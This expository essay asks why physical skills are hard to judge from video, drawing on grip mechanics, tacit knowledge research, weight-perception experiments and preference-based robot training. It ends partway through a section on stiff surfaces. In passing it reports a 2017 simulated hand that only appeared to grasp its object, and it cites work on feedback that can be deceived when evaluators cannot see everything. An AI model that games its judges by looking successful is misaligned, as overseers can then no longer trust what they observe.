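# Why people can perform physical skills they cannot reliably judge from recordings

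## What doing a physical skill and judging a recording of it each require

Physical skill is the trained ability to move one's body or a tool to achieve an intended result. People usually assess it by watching, now often on video. Coaches review match footage, instructors mark recorded exercises, and some researchers train robots on people's judgments of short clips. But people who can perform a skill often can't tell from a recording whether someone else performed it well, sometimes because of limits in the recording and sometimes because of limits in the viewer.

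The *performer* is the person or machine that carries out the skill, and the *judge* is the person or model that uses a recording to rate how well it was done. They work from very different evidence, even for an act as small as picking up an egg.

### Gripping an egg

A thumb and a finger press on the egg from opposite sides. The force perpendicular to the shell is the grip force, and the force along its surface, which here comes from the egg's weight, is the load force. *The role of skin mechanics in contact force variation* gives the condition for the egg not to slip as F_L < μF_G, meaning that the load force must be smaller than the grip force multiplied by the coefficient of friction between skin and shell. A 60-gram egg weighs about 0.6 newtons, so if thumb and finger share the load equally and the coefficient is 0.5, each must press with more than 0.6 newtons. People press somewhat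 harder than the minimum, and *Assessment of Hand Function Through the Coordination of Contact Forces* treats the excess as a safety margin.

A person can hold a raw egg with a wide range of grip forces without breaking it. The robot gripper in *Modeling of a Soft-Rigid Gripper Actuated by a Linear-Extension Soft Pneumatic Actuator* handled one with its force limit at 2 newtons. Hammershøj, Kristiansen and Steenfeldt (2021), in *Dual-Purpose Poultry in Organic Egg Production and Effects on Egg Quality Parameters*, tested 990 eggs from four types of hen and found average breaking forces between 38 and 51 newtons. Fingertips may break a shell at a different force than a testing machine does, and weak shells break at lower forces.

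The performer has several sources of information for staying inside that range. One is *proprioception*, the sense of one's own joint positions, movement and muscular effort (for a robot, its joint readings). *Stretching the skin immediately enhances perceived stiffness* describes the receptors behind it: muscle spindles respond to a muscle's length and the speed at which it shortens, and Golgi tendon organs respond to tension in the tendon. Touch is another source. Some receptors in the skin respond to the tiny vibrations of a slip, and others respond to steady pressure and stretch. No receptor measures stiffness directly, so the nervous system works it out from how far the fingers moved and how hard they pushed. A person therefore has to press the egg to feel its resistance.

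Two eyes and a moving head also help the performer judge depth, and the performer can correct mistakes during the action. When a contact feels different from what the performer expected, the grip changes about 100 milliseconds later, according to *Hierarchical Human-Inspired Control Strategies for Prosthetic Hands*. People also plan for fragility. In the lifting tests of *Improving Fine Control of Grasping Force during Hand–Object Interactions*, they squeezed heavy objects harder and fragile ones more gently.

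Experiments with anaesthetic show how much handling objects depends on touch. *Control of Precision Grip Force in Lifting and Holding of Low-Mass Objects* reports that people with numb fingers tend to grip far too hard for the load, and *Biomechanics of the finger pad in response to torsion* notes that numbness badly impairs even the simplest handling tasks. These people can still see, so sight evidently does not make up for the lost touch. This suggests that someone who has only a recording may struggle to judge the skill.

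An ordinary video of the same grip shows it in two dimensions, from one viewpoint and at a fixed frame rate, and does not record force. At 30 frames a second, the 100 milliseconds before a correction take up three frames. In measurements by Hammershøj and colleagues, the shell deformed by about 1 percent of its diameter of 42 to 43 millimetres, or roughly 0.4 millimetres, before it broke. If the egg is 200 pixels wide on the screen, that is two pixels, and two safe grips differ by less. The soft fingertip flattens more visibly, but the finger tends to block the camera's view of the contact. The judge also cannot change the viewpoint or squeeze the egg.

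Video records the *kinematics* of a movement, meaning its positions, speeds and accelerations, but not its *dynamics*, the forces, masses and friction that cause it. Whether a grip is good depends largely on dynamics.

Engineers who want robots to learn from videos of human hands have found that the videos lack information about contact force. *FACT* (2026) calls the large collections of first-person video "largely force-blind" and offers 2,000 hours of human handling with measured force. *Dex-X* (2026) uses a simulator to reconstruct the missing contact signals from ordinary videos. *Feel the Force* (2025) put a touch-sensitive glove on the demonstrator, although the glove combines sideways and perpendicular forces and so loses their direction. The sensor in *TacClip* (2026) clips onto the finger and leaves the pad bare, so the person can still feel the object. Each of these systems supplies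 an *instrument reading*, a measurement by sensor or simulator that can be used to check a judge's verdict. A reconstructed force is the weakest check because it can be no more accurate than the simulation.

### When judging is easier than doing

In most discussions of skill and problem-solving, recognising a good result is usually easier than producing one, the reverse of the pattern described here for physical skills. This difference in difficulty is called the *generator–verifier gap*. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the idea to two older distinctions: psychologists distinguish recalling a fact from recognising it, and computer scientists distinguish finding a solution from checking it. The usual explanation for the gap is that producing a result requires searching for it. Somebody who can check answers could in principle produce one by proposing candidates and testing each, as *Rubric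 Curriculum RL* (2026) points out, so producing is harder because of the work of going through all the candidates.

Measurements support this, at least for mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three language models solve hard problems and then check their own solutions step by step, with human annotators as the reference. On all but a few problems, the models checked steps correctly more often than they wrote correct steps.

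The best-known physical example is a backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to flip backwards repeatedly and land upright. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the task as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". Anyone can see whether the robot flipped and landed, but it took the team two hours to write a formula for it. The formula rewarded backward rotation and increased the reward for height, joint effort in the direction of movement, and backward travel. The flip it produced was noticeably less elegant than the one a person taught by judging.

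Showing the robot what to do was no easier. In *imitation learning*, a machine learns to copy a *demonstration*, which is a recorded performance. This suits tasks that a person can carry out in a way the machine can copy. No person has a body like Hopper's, and Christiano and colleagues give robots with very un-human shapes as their example of where imitation fails.

They instead used *preference comparisons*, which are judgments of which of two recorded performances is better. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that a trained machine uses to choose its actions. The robot's policy starts out producing random movements. From time to time the system sends a person two clips, each one to two seconds long, and the person picks the one closer to a backflip. A second network, the *reward model*, learns from these choices to score performances. The system then adjusts the policy by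 trial and error to raise its score, and takes the next clips from the robot's new attempts.

Training Hopper, a simulated robot, required about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy gathered about 70 hours of experience. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) says that, for the method in general, a person has to review around 0.1 percent of the behaviour.

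Comparisons are attractive when people can recognise a behaviour that they cannot demonstrate. People also give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, as Christiano and colleagues found. Comparisons also do not limit the machine to human ability. A demonstrator has to know roughly the best way to do the task, as Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) observe in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, and a machine that follows demonstrations typically does not end up far better than people.

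The backflip was an unusually easy test for two reasons. Success depended almost entirely on how the body moved, so the clips showed nearly everything that mattered. The judges were also the researchers themselves, who knew what they wanted to see.

### When doing is easier than judging

Leike and colleagues described the ease of evaluation as an assumption that holds for many tasks, and they named an exception. A yes-or-no answer takes no effort to produce, but checking it may require working through the whole problem. They proposed asking for an explanation as well, because spotting a bad explanation is usually easier than writing a good one. This is not much use for judging a grip, because much of what the performer knows is *tacit motor knowledge*, which shows in skilled movement but which the performer cannot fully put into words.

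The *inverted gap* is the case in which producing a good result is easier than recognising one from the evidence available to the judge. It can arise when many different results are acceptable. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that when a question has many correct answers, the producer needs only one and can pick an easy one, but the checker has to sort out the borderline cases. In an extreme example from computing, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it stops. Holding an egg is a mild example. The performer can aim for the middle of the range of grip force, well away from both slipping and cracking, while the judge may have to say whether a particular squeeze came close to breaking the shell.

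Performing and judging also differ in the evidence available, and for physical skill this probably matters more than the difference in search. The argument from search depends on the checker seeing the whole candidate. This is true of a written proof, but when someone grips an egg, the candidate is a pattern of forces over time, and a recording shows only a flat picture of some of its effects. The performer did most of the searching long ago, in practice, and now checks each new attempt by touch as it happens, with better information than someone watching the recording has.

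Whether a skill is harder to judge than to perform therefore depends on both the task and the kind of evidence available. With a force sensor under the fingertips, judging may well become easier than performing, since reading a number off a display is easier than handling an egg.

### Three reasons why a judge fails

A verdict on a video can be wrong because the recording lacks information the judge needs. Two grips of different strength may look the same on video, and then no judge, human or machine, can do better than guess from what is usual. The standard versions of the simulated robot tasks used by Christiano and colleagues penalise large torques, the turning forces at the joints, but the team dropped the penalty because a person watching the clips cannot see torques. Earlier analyses of human feedback had assumed that the evaluator observes everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang,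 Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that without this assumption, the feedback sometimes still determines what the person values, but in other realistic cases leaves an ambiguity that no further feedback of the same kind removes.

The problem may instead be *unread information*, which the recording contains but people cannot extract. *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force* (2026) uses a model's estimates of force from images as training labels for a robot, which suggests that images contain at least some information about force. It is harder to tell how much, because a model can also score well by learning which forces usually occur in a certain kind of scene, without detecting the force in a particular clip. Distinguishing these explanations would require instrument readings from performances that look alike but differ in force.

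Another problem is the *missing standard*, where the judge sees well enough what happened but does not know what good performance is. A viewer may notice exactly how far a gymnast's knees bend on landing without knowing how far they should bend. To guard against this, Christiano and colleagues told the contractors they hired to compare clips of Atari video games to play each game for five minutes first, because short clips often do not show what a game is about. For the robot tasks, they wrote the standard out. Contractors judging Hopper's ordinary running, for instance, were to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to use height as the tie-breaker. Contractors could also press a "can't tell" button, and the system left those answers out of the training data.

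Psychologists who study judgment have a similar division, with numbers attached. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, pooled 31 studies in which people judged things such as the severity of an illness or the prospects of a company. The model behind these studies breaks a judge's accuracy, r_a, into factors. Leaving aside a further term that is usually small,

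r_a = G × R_e × R_s

where r_a is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. R_e is how well the available cues predict the truth, R_s is how consistently the judge uses the cues, and G is how closely the judge's use of them matches their real bearing on the outcome. Because the factors multiply, each one sets a ceiling. If R_e is 0.5, a perfectly steady and knowledgeable judge still gets no further than 0.5.

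A low R_e corresponds to missing information, and a low G to a missing standard. Unread information has no clear counterpart, because most of these studies gave judges the cues in ready-made profiles, whereas someone watching a video has to find the cues first.

One of the pooled studies shows why the division is useful. Three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, on 193 biopsy slides, and their ratings had a correlation of −0.001 with how long the patients lived. We can't tell from that figure alone whether the slides held no information about survival or the pathologists looked at the wrong features. If a recording lacks the information a judge needs, more instruction won't help, but another camera or a sensor might. If the information is there but the judge misses it, the remedy is a trained eye or a model that can extract it. Instruction is the remedy when the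 judge lacks a standard.

Which explanation applies depends a good deal on the property being judged. A recording shows force, or how hard the performer presses or strikes, only through its effects. Contact, or whether and where two surfaces touch, is visible in principle, but hands can block the view and a flat image is ambiguous in depth. The 2017 project also produced a simulated hand that only seemed to grasp its object. A recording preserves timing, or when one event happens relative to another, down to the interval between frames. Intent is what the performer was trying to do, and even sensors under the fingertips could not show whether someone dropped an egg on purpose.

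## What skilled people know but cannot state

Judges might do better if performers could tell them what to look for, but performers often can't. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example, from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right. The bicycle then follows a curve, and the rider feels a push back to the left that counters the fall. Polanyi noted that for a given lean, the curvature of the path has to be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. In symbols,

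1/r = g × tan θ / v²

where r is the radius of the curve, θ the angle of lean, v the speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. A cyclist leaning by 5 degrees at 5 metres per second needs a curve with a radius of about 29 metres, and at half that speed a radius of about 7 metres. Cyclists steer roughly like this without knowing the rule. Polanyi added that the rule would not teach anyone to ride, because a rider can't steer by calculation and the rule leaves out other things that matter in practice.

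### Knowing how and knowing that

Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, had drawn a related distinction in a 1945 paper to the Aristotelian Society. He argued that knowing how to ride a bicycle is different from knowing a fact, such as that London is in the United Kingdom. He was arguing against intellectualism, the view that acting intelligently means first consulting facts about how to act. He objected that consulting a fact is itself something people do well or badly. If doing it well meant first consulting another fact, that step would require the same, and nobody could ever begin to act.

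Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended intellectualism in *Knowing How* (2001). They replied that people can use facts without consulting them. Someone who opens a door by turning the knob knows that this opens doors, but doesn't have to think about it first. They also argued from grammar that "She knows how to ride a bicycle" has the same structure as "she knows where to find a bicycle", and knowing where to find one is plainly knowledge of a fact. On their account, the cyclist knows of some way of riding that it is a way for her to ride. She knows this in a practical manner, tied to what she is disposed to do, and "this way" may be all she can say about it. They also distinguished knowing how to do something from being able to do it, since a ski instructor may know how to do a stunt that she can't do herself.

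If this reply is right, being unable to explain a skill doesn't show that a person lacks knowledge of facts. A cyclist who can't explain her steering may still have that knowledge but lack a description of it. Critics answer that the "practical manner" is Ryle's knowing how under another name. The dispute matters less for judging than it seems, because both sides accept that a skilled person may have no description to give a judge. Experiments can show how often this happens and how much the person is unable to say.

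### Typists and ball catchers

Typing is a convenient skill to test because every key has one correct place. Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013), in *What skilled typists don’t know about the QWERTY keyboard*, tested skilled typists' knowledge of key locations through free recall, cued recall and recognition, and found it incomplete and inaccurate. Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to ‘let your fingers do the walking’* (2013) reports that 100 students and local residents averaged 72 words a minute on a typing test, or about six keystrokes a second, with 94 percent accuracy. In the free recall test that followed, they had 80 seconds to write the letters on a blank keyboard and placed an average of 15 of the 26 correctly.

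Part of this failure came from the form of the question. When the researchers asked about one key at a time, accuracy rose from 57 to 79 percent, still well below the typists' accuracy when typing. Using their hands also helped typists in *Do you know where your fingers have been?* (2010), in which skilled typists judged the direction of one letter from another. Those who typed the two letters first made smaller errors and answered faster than those who had to imagine the keyboard.

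The usual theory of automatic skills is that people start out conscious of each step and lose that awareness with practice. Snyder and colleagues tested this by teaching 24 skilled typists the Dvorak keyboard, which arranges the letters differently. After reaching a reasonable standard, the typists could place only 17 letters. The researchers found no difference between their knowledge of the new keyboard after about two hours and their knowledge of the old one after about 12 years. So these typists had probably never had a mental map of the keys to forget. They were already skilled on another keyboard, though, and complete beginners may learn differently. Gordon Logan, who supervised the work, recalled that typing classes in his boyhood began with memorising the keyboard.

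Typists may have no use for a map of the keyboard, but ball catchers fail to report the signal that guides their movement. In *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010) studied how people catch balls thrown straight at them, where the catcher only has to decide whether to move forwards or backwards. The signal is the angle of gaze, α, which is how far above the horizontal the catcher looks to follow the ball.

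Suppose the ball leaves at eye height, meets no air resistance and will reach the catcher's eye after a time T. At time t its height above eye level is (g × t / 2) × (T − t), and its remaining distance from the catcher is v × (T − t), where v is its horizontal speed. The tangent of α is height divided by distance, so T − t cancels:

tan α = g × t / (2v)

The tangent therefore grows at a steady rate for the whole flight, and the gaze keeps rising even while the ball is coming down. The gaze rises and then falls if the ball will drop short, and rises faster and faster if it will go over the catcher's head. Runners adjust their speed to keep the tangent growing steadily, and this account explains 99 percent of the variance in the data on such catches.

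Catchers describe something different. In the first experiment by Reed and colleagues, 18 people who rated themselves above average at ball games explained how they would know which way to move. Only one mentioned the angle of gaze, and he was a physics student who had just tried to derive the answer. Some of the others credited experience. The rest said they watched for the highest point of the flight and checked whether it was halfway between them and the thrower. They can't be doing this, because fielders start running before the ball reaches its highest point, and nothing marks that point from the catcher's position.

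In the second experiment, 24 students learned about the angle of gaze and then described how it would change for five kinds of throw. Accuracy reached 98 percent for some throws but was 28 percent for the ball caught in front of the eyes, where most students thought their gaze would go up and then down. They were equally confident about every throw. The scoring is a weakness because three judges marked free-form descriptions, and their agreement coefficient was only 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

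The third experiment avoided this by offering seven ready-made descriptions. Nine students each tried to catch 20 balls while attending to their gaze, and chose a description straight after each attempt. A camera filmed the ball and the catcher's head from the side, so the researchers could work out the actual angle of gaze every 40 milliseconds. For the catch nearest to eye level, one student correctly chose "up at a decreasing rate". Six chose up and then constant, and two said their gaze had dropped sharply at the end, when it had still been rising. The sample was small, and the six were not far wrong, since the rise does flatten out. Reed and colleagues reply that catchers in an earlier study controlled the rise at steeper angles than these, so it was evidently large enough for the eyes to detect.

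### Golfers and a patient with amnesia

*When Performance Fails* (Beilock, 2003) reprints golf putting experiments that Beilock published with Thomas Carr in 2001. In one experiment, experienced golfers and novices putted on an indoor green, half with a normal putter and half with a "funny putter" that was S-shaped and oddly weighted. They wrote down the steps of a typical putt and then, when asked without warning, the steps of the putt they had just taken. Later they described another putt, this time knowing beforehand that they would be asked. The table gives the average number of steps they listed.

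| Group | Typical putt | Last putt, no warning | Last putt, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, normal putter | 6.69 | 9.28 | 9.78 |
| Novices, funny putter | 6.67 | 9.11 | 9.83 |
| Experienced, normal putter | 8.79 | 7.11 | 8.60 |
| Experienced, funny putter | 10.30 | 11.89 | 11.78 |

When using a normal putter, the experienced golfers wrote more than the novices about putting in general, but less about the putt they had just made. With a strange putter, they wrote more than the novices about the putt they had just made, presumably because the club forced them to attend to their movements again. Beilock and Carr concluded that practised golfers putt without attending to each step, and so remember little of the stroke.

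Their evidence is weaker than the typing and catching results. They compared different people, so they did not show that any one golfer recalled less as he or she improved. They also counted steps without checking whether the steps were true. In *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson also object to the instructions, which told golfers to describe the putt so that a friend could repeat it. This invites golfers to give a lesson, which they can assemble from what instructors have told them. Arsal and colleagues had 52 golfers think aloud while they putted. The more skilled group voiced more thoughts than the less skilled group, but the two did not differ significantly in how many thoughts concerned the mechanics of the stroke. Skilled golfers evidently think a good deal while putting, and the evidence that they become less aware of the mechanics is mixed.

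Describing a stroke can also harm it. In *Overthinking skilled motor performance*, Flegal and Anderson taught golfers of low and intermediate skill an unusual putting task. Some then described their actions in detail, while the others did an unrelated verbal task. When they putted again, the more skilled golfers who had described their actions found it harder to regain their earlier standard than those who had not.

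The patient known as H.M. had almost no memory of his practice. In 1953, when he was 27, a surgeon removed tissue from both temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could form hardly any lasting memories of events. His intelligence did not suffer. *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968) gives his 1962 IQ as 118 and his score on a comparable memory scale as 64. After six months in a job mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard displays, he could not describe the work.

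Brenda Milner had the amnesic patient H.M. trace a figure while seeing his hand only in a mirror, so he had to learn to move against what he saw. Atlantic OER's *Introduction to Memory* gives the training as 30 trials over three days. Milner recalled at a 2013 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) that he learned at a normal rate, but on the last trial did not know he had done the task before.

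According to Macmillan's *Implicit memory without explicit memory*, H.M. did seven trials a session on three successive days, with further sessions after a week, 15 days and nearly a year. Researchers counted how often his stylus left the outline of a star, and he still had the skill after the longest gap. Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues (1993) later repeated the test with several amnesic patients and with people who had Alzheimer's disease. Both groups learned and kept the skill as well as healthy people did, despite poor memory of having practised, and could transfer it to a new pattern.

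H.M.'s improvement can't have come from remembering what had worked the day before. But he forgot the practice, whereas the ball catchers misdescribed a movement they had just made. He also forgot the task between sessions, so someone presumably had to explain it each time, and an intellectualist can fairly count what he was told as factual knowledge that he needed.

### How the body corrects a movement without words

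Catching a ball shows how a movement can be accurate without a description. The catcher's eyes follow the ball, and the nervous system registers how quickly the gaze is rising. If the gaze begins to fall while the catcher is running forwards, the ball will land in front, and the catcher speeds up. If the gaze rises faster and faster, the ball will land behind, and the catcher slows down. Each change of speed alters the angle of the gaze, which leads to the next correction. Catchers reach the ball through these corrections without ever working out where it will land, so they couldn't report the landing point.

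Holding an egg depends on the same kind of loop, with touch in place of sight. When the egg slips or weighs more than expected, the muscles adjust, and the person may notice only that the egg stayed where it was. These loops carry signals about pressure, slip and torque from sensors to muscles without anyone having to describe or picture them. A typist who makes six keystrokes a second has about 170 milliseconds for each, which leaves hardly any time to do either.

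People may learn a skill in a form that words cannot express. Reed and colleagues describe a small artificial neural network that used the changing angle of gaze to set acceleration forwards or backwards. After about 50 rounds of selecting and recombining the best versions, the network arrived at the same strategy as people. Nobody had programmed the rule, which existed only in the strengths of the network's connections. Reed and colleagues assume that a catcher's brain holds the rule in a similar way. Some psychologists object that failing to report connection strengths is no evidence of unconscious knowledge, since nobody could report them. The catching experiments partly answer this objection because the researchers asked participants about the direction of gaze, which people can normally report.

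Rieger and Bart (2016), in *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing*, asked typists how much they attended to touch and to the feel of their movements. Ten-finger typists reported paying no more attention to these than self-taught typists did, but using them more to detect errors. Rieger and Bart infer that people may process touch and movement largely outside conscious control until an error occurs. However, the study relies on typists' reports about their own typing, and the keyboard tests give some reason to distrust such reports.

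### Why an unstated skill can still be judged

People may be able to recognise a good performance even if they cannot state what makes it good, just as they recognise faces without being able to say how. University of Michigan's *Over-thinking and motor skills* mentions earlier research in which witnesses recognised a face less accurately after describing it from memory. If people recognised faces by checking them against a description, describing the face should not have made the witnesses less accurate.

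Laboratory experiments have found the same with rules that people learn without noticing. In experiments that Arthur Reber began in 1967, participants saw strings of letters that followed an artificial grammar. Afterwards they could tell which new strings obeyed the grammar, but they could not state its rules. Psychologists still dispute how unconscious this knowledge is, but the participants clearly judged better than they explained. Similarly, the researchers who taught a simulated robot to do a backflip found it much easier to pick the better of two clips than to write a formula for the movement.

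Tacit knowledge therefore does not produce an inverted gap by itself, but it does explain why judges so often lack a reliable checklist. The obvious way to get one is to interview the best performers, and the catching experiments show how this can go wrong. Judges using a checklist based on those interviews would look for a gaze that rises and then falls, but a fielder who moved that way would miss the ball. The performers' confidence would not help judges spot the error. In the third experiment, the more skilled players were more confident before they caught a ball but no more accurate, although only two of the nine counted as skilled. Performers may still recognise good work better than other people do, even if they cannot explain it.

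Whether a judge can manage without a checklist depends on what the recording contains. The camera beside the ball catchers recorded the angle they could not report, so anyone could have checked their accounts by measuring it on the film with a protractor. A judge watching a film of a hand holding an egg has to infer the grip force from visible movement.

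## Judging force and weight from movement

When a force moves a person's whole body, viewers can infer it surprisingly well. The best evidence comes from *point-light displays*, films that show only bright spots on a person's joints. In *The limits of visual mass perception*, Shim, Hecht and colleagues (2009) trace the technique to Étienne-Jules Marey, who photographed actors with shiny buttons on their joints in the nineteenth century. The psychologist Gunnar Johansson later popularised it. From the moving spots alone, viewers can recognise a walker's sex or a friend's walk, and they can tell a person from a puppet in under half a second. The displays suit research on force because they show movement while hiding strained faces and bulging muscles.

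### Weight seen in moving dots

Runeson and Frykholm (1981), in *Visual perception of lifted weight*, filmed a person lifting and carrying a box so that only 21 bright patches on the person and the box were visible. Twenty-six observers judged the weight. As a reference, before each block of five trials, they saw a lift from the middle of the range and learned its true weight. For every extra 10 kilograms in the box, their estimates rose by an average of 8.7 kilograms, with a standard deviation of 3.8 kilograms.

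In a second paper, published in 1983, Runeson and Frykholm had lifters pretend that the box had a different weight. Observers judged both the real and the pretended weight with fair accuracy. The paper also dealt with the weight a lifter expects, which can show in a lift because people brace for it before the box leaves the floor and have to correct themselves if they were wrong.

Runeson and Frykholm thought that balance gave the lifters away. A person holding a box in front of the body has to lean back, or the weight will tip the person forwards. If the lifter has mass M and leans back by a distance b, and the box has mass m and sits a distance d in front of the feet, balance requires roughly

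M × b = m × d

To stay balanced, a 70-kilogram lifter holding a 10-kilogram box 40 centimetres in front has to lean back by about 6 centimetres. With a 20-kilogram box, the lifter has to lean back by about 11. Anyone can make a nearly empty box look heavy by lifting it slowly, but leaning back by 11 centimetres as well would bring the lifter close to toppling over without a heavy box to balance the lean.

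A lean is also visible in a still picture. Valenti and Costall (1997) found in *Visual Perception of Lifted Weight From Kinematic and Static (Photographic) Displays* that observers could distinguish weights well even from photographs of some phases of a lift. Posture therefore provides some of the information, and a judge can study it with the video paused.

Runeson and Frykholm's general principle, the kinematic specification of dynamics, is that the forces behind a movement shape it in characteristic ways, so an observer can perceive the forces by watching the movement. Bingham (1987) specified in *Kinematic Form and Scaling* that the principle applies only "if and when and to the extent that there is a unique relation" between movement and force. This means the force must change the movement, and nothing else may produce or cancel the same change.

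A weight bouncing on a spring shows how the condition can fail. If x is how far the weight has stretched the spring, k the spring's stiffness, m the mass and g the acceleration due to gravity, then

acceleration = g − (k/m) × x

The movement of a weight on a spring depends only on the ratio of the spring's stiffness, k, to the weight's mass, m. Doubling both leaves the movement unchanged, so even with a perfect film, a viewer could not tell a heavy weight on a stiff spring from a light weight on a soft one. Muscles are a little like springs whose stiffness a person can change, so a film of someone lifting a weight can be ambiguous in the same way.

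### Weight and effort

Bingham tested this with one-arm curls, in which the lifter bends the elbow to raise a barbell. Three lifters stood with their backs against a wall and their elbows on a block so that they could not lean. Nine students judged the weight from the movement of patches of tape on the lifters. When the students had no reference, the actual weight accounted for 34 to 59 percent of the variation in their estimates, depending on the lifter. This rose to 43 to 62 percent after they had seen a lift of known weight and learned each lifter's maximum. The students tended to overestimate light weights. For the weakest lifter, the best-fitting line through the estimates made without a reference gave a weight of 15 pounds for an empty cardboard tube.

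In a second experiment, Bingham fitted the lifters with wrist braces, hid shoulder movement and left out weights that a lifter could not raise three times in a row. Observers now saw little more than an elbow bending. The actual weight accounted for only 2 to 5 percent of the variation in their judgments without a reference and 10 to 21 percent with one. Observers had evidently relied heavily on small movements of the shoulder and wrist before, although removing failed attempts must also have made the task harder.

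Measurements of two more lifters showed why the elbow was so uninformative. The pattern of speed hardly changed from light to medium weights, which Bingham attributed to the muscles stiffening in proportion to the load. Heavy weights slowed the forearm about halfway up, where it is horizontal and the weight has the most leverage. Observers' estimates were also flat for the lighter weights and then rose steeply for the heavier ones.

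Bingham's observers also rated effort, as a percentage of the most the lifter could manage. These ratings stayed the same whether or not the observers had a reference, while their estimates in pounds shifted. So movement seems to show how hard a lift is for the lifter more directly than it shows the weight.

An experiment by Shim and colleagues supports this. Separate groups of observers each watched one of two lifters, a 58-kilogram gymnast or a 141-kilogram man. They gave similar estimates of the weight of a 29.5-kilogram box lifted by the gymnast and a 75-kilogram box lifted by the man, each about half the lifter's own body mass. They also missed the difference in the lifters' size, estimating the gymnast's body mass at 83 kilograms on average and the man's at 75.

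If a strong person and a weak person apply the same force, someone comparing them on video may think the weak one is applying more.

### Reading the forces or using rough cues

David Gilden and Dennis Proffitt argued that people do not perceive forces in movement at all. In their view, people apply *heuristics*, simple rules that are often right and sometimes badly wrong. Much of the dispute concerned collisions, where physics gives an exact answer. When two objects collide and no outside force interferes, the changes in their velocities are in inverse proportion to their masses:

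m₁/m₂ = (change in velocity of object 2) / (change in velocity of object 1)

A film of the collision therefore shows enough to calculate the ratio of the masses. But people may rely on an easier rule, such as "the object that moves faster afterwards is lighter". Suppose a ball rolling at 3 metres per second hits a stationary ball, bounces back at 1 metre per second and sends the other forwards at 2. The first ball's velocity has changed by 4 metres per second and the second's by 2, so the second ball is twice as heavy. The rule gives the wrong answer here because the heavier ball moves faster after the collision.

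In the title of a 1995 reply, Runeson argued that support for the heuristic model "is based on suboptimal observer performance". On this view, errors by some observers do not show that better observers also rely on rules.

Gilden and Proffitt had also suggested that the lifting results were an artefact of the reference lift, since observers might have ranked the movements and used the known weight to turn the ranking into kilograms. In later experiments, observers who had lifted a known weight themselves made smaller random errors, much like those who saw a reference lift, so the filmed reference was not essential. But the reference lift also biased the estimates by compressing their range. Bingham's observers, however, gave roughly sensible weights for the curls before they had any reference.

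Other experiments looked for the features that observers use to judge weight. Shim and Carlton (1997), in *Perception of kinematic characteristics in the motion of lifted weight*, showed that 30 observers could identify weights of 5 to 25 kilograms from the lift alone. Seeing the person walk with the weight or put it down did not help significantly. They then measured four lifters and found that the speed of the lift, the angle of the hip and the dwell time all changed with the weight. When they manipulated the three separately, speed had the largest effect on observers' judgments.

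Shim and colleagues later tested speed directly by showing 68 observers films of lifts played at 0.8 to 1.2 times their real speed. The box seemed lighter as playback got faster. Playing a film 1.2 times as fast multiplies every acceleration in it by 1.44, so falling objects no longer move as they would under normal gravity. Observers who could fully read the forces should have noticed something wrong, but most did not. A couple were so sure of a trick that they gave the same weight on all 15 trials. A judge who slows a clip slightly to see it better may therefore overestimate the load.

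Observers did much better when they could see the lifter, so speed can't be the whole explanation. The correlation between actual and estimated weight was about 0.9 when the film showed both the lifter and the box, but 0.52 when it showed only the box. Estimates of a 22.7-kilogram box also varied less with playback speed when the lifter was visible. Observers apparently combine a rough rule about speed with better information from the lifter's body.

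People also judge weight from cues other than movement, such as the size of the object. Grierson, Ohson and Lyons (2013), in *The relative influences of movement kinematics and extrinsic object characteristics*, showed people lifts of small, medium and large boxes weighing 25, 50 or 75 pounds. The size of the box and the lifter's movement independently affected the estimates. People estimated weight more accurately from ordinary video than from any of the point-light displays. Results from point-light displays therefore probably underestimate how well people can judge weight from a normal recording.

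Accuracy depends heavily on the conditions. In the best condition Shim and colleagues tested, 18 observers lifted a 15.9-kilogram box themselves, saw the lifter do the same, and then judged boxes of 2.3 to 29.5 kilograms. Their average error was 4.0 kilograms. In another experiment, 20 people without a reference lift named the weight and also pulled on a pair of handles as if lifting the box. After watching a 23-kilogram lift, they typically said 14 kilograms but pulled with the force needed to lift 45. They also pulled about 45 when the experimenter asked them to pull 14 kilograms, so their two answers were consistent with each other, though both were wrong.

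People can thus put one person's lifts in roughly the right order, but they are much less reliable at judging the weight in kilograms. It may be impossible to determine whether they do this by perceiving forces or by applying rules, as Heiko Hecht, one of the researchers in the 2009 study, argued in an earlier paper. On either account, people can judge force from a recording only if the force has some visible effect.

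### When a stiff surface hides the force

A force often has almost no visible effect when a hand presses on something stiff. For a simple spring, the surface moves by

movement = force / stiffness

If the stiffness is 10 newtons per millimetre, a force of 10 newtons pushes the surface in by 1 millimetre, and doubling the force pushes it in only 1 millimetre further. The table shows how far an extra 10 newtons moves surfaces of different stiffness, and how large that movement would appear in a camera picture that covers half a metre and is 1,920 pixels wide.

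| Stiffness (newtons per millimetre) | Extra movement | Movement on screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 mm | 38 pixels |
| 10 | 1 mm | 4 pixels |
| 100 | 0.1 mm | 0.4 pixels |
| 1,000 | 0.01 mm | 0.04 pixels |

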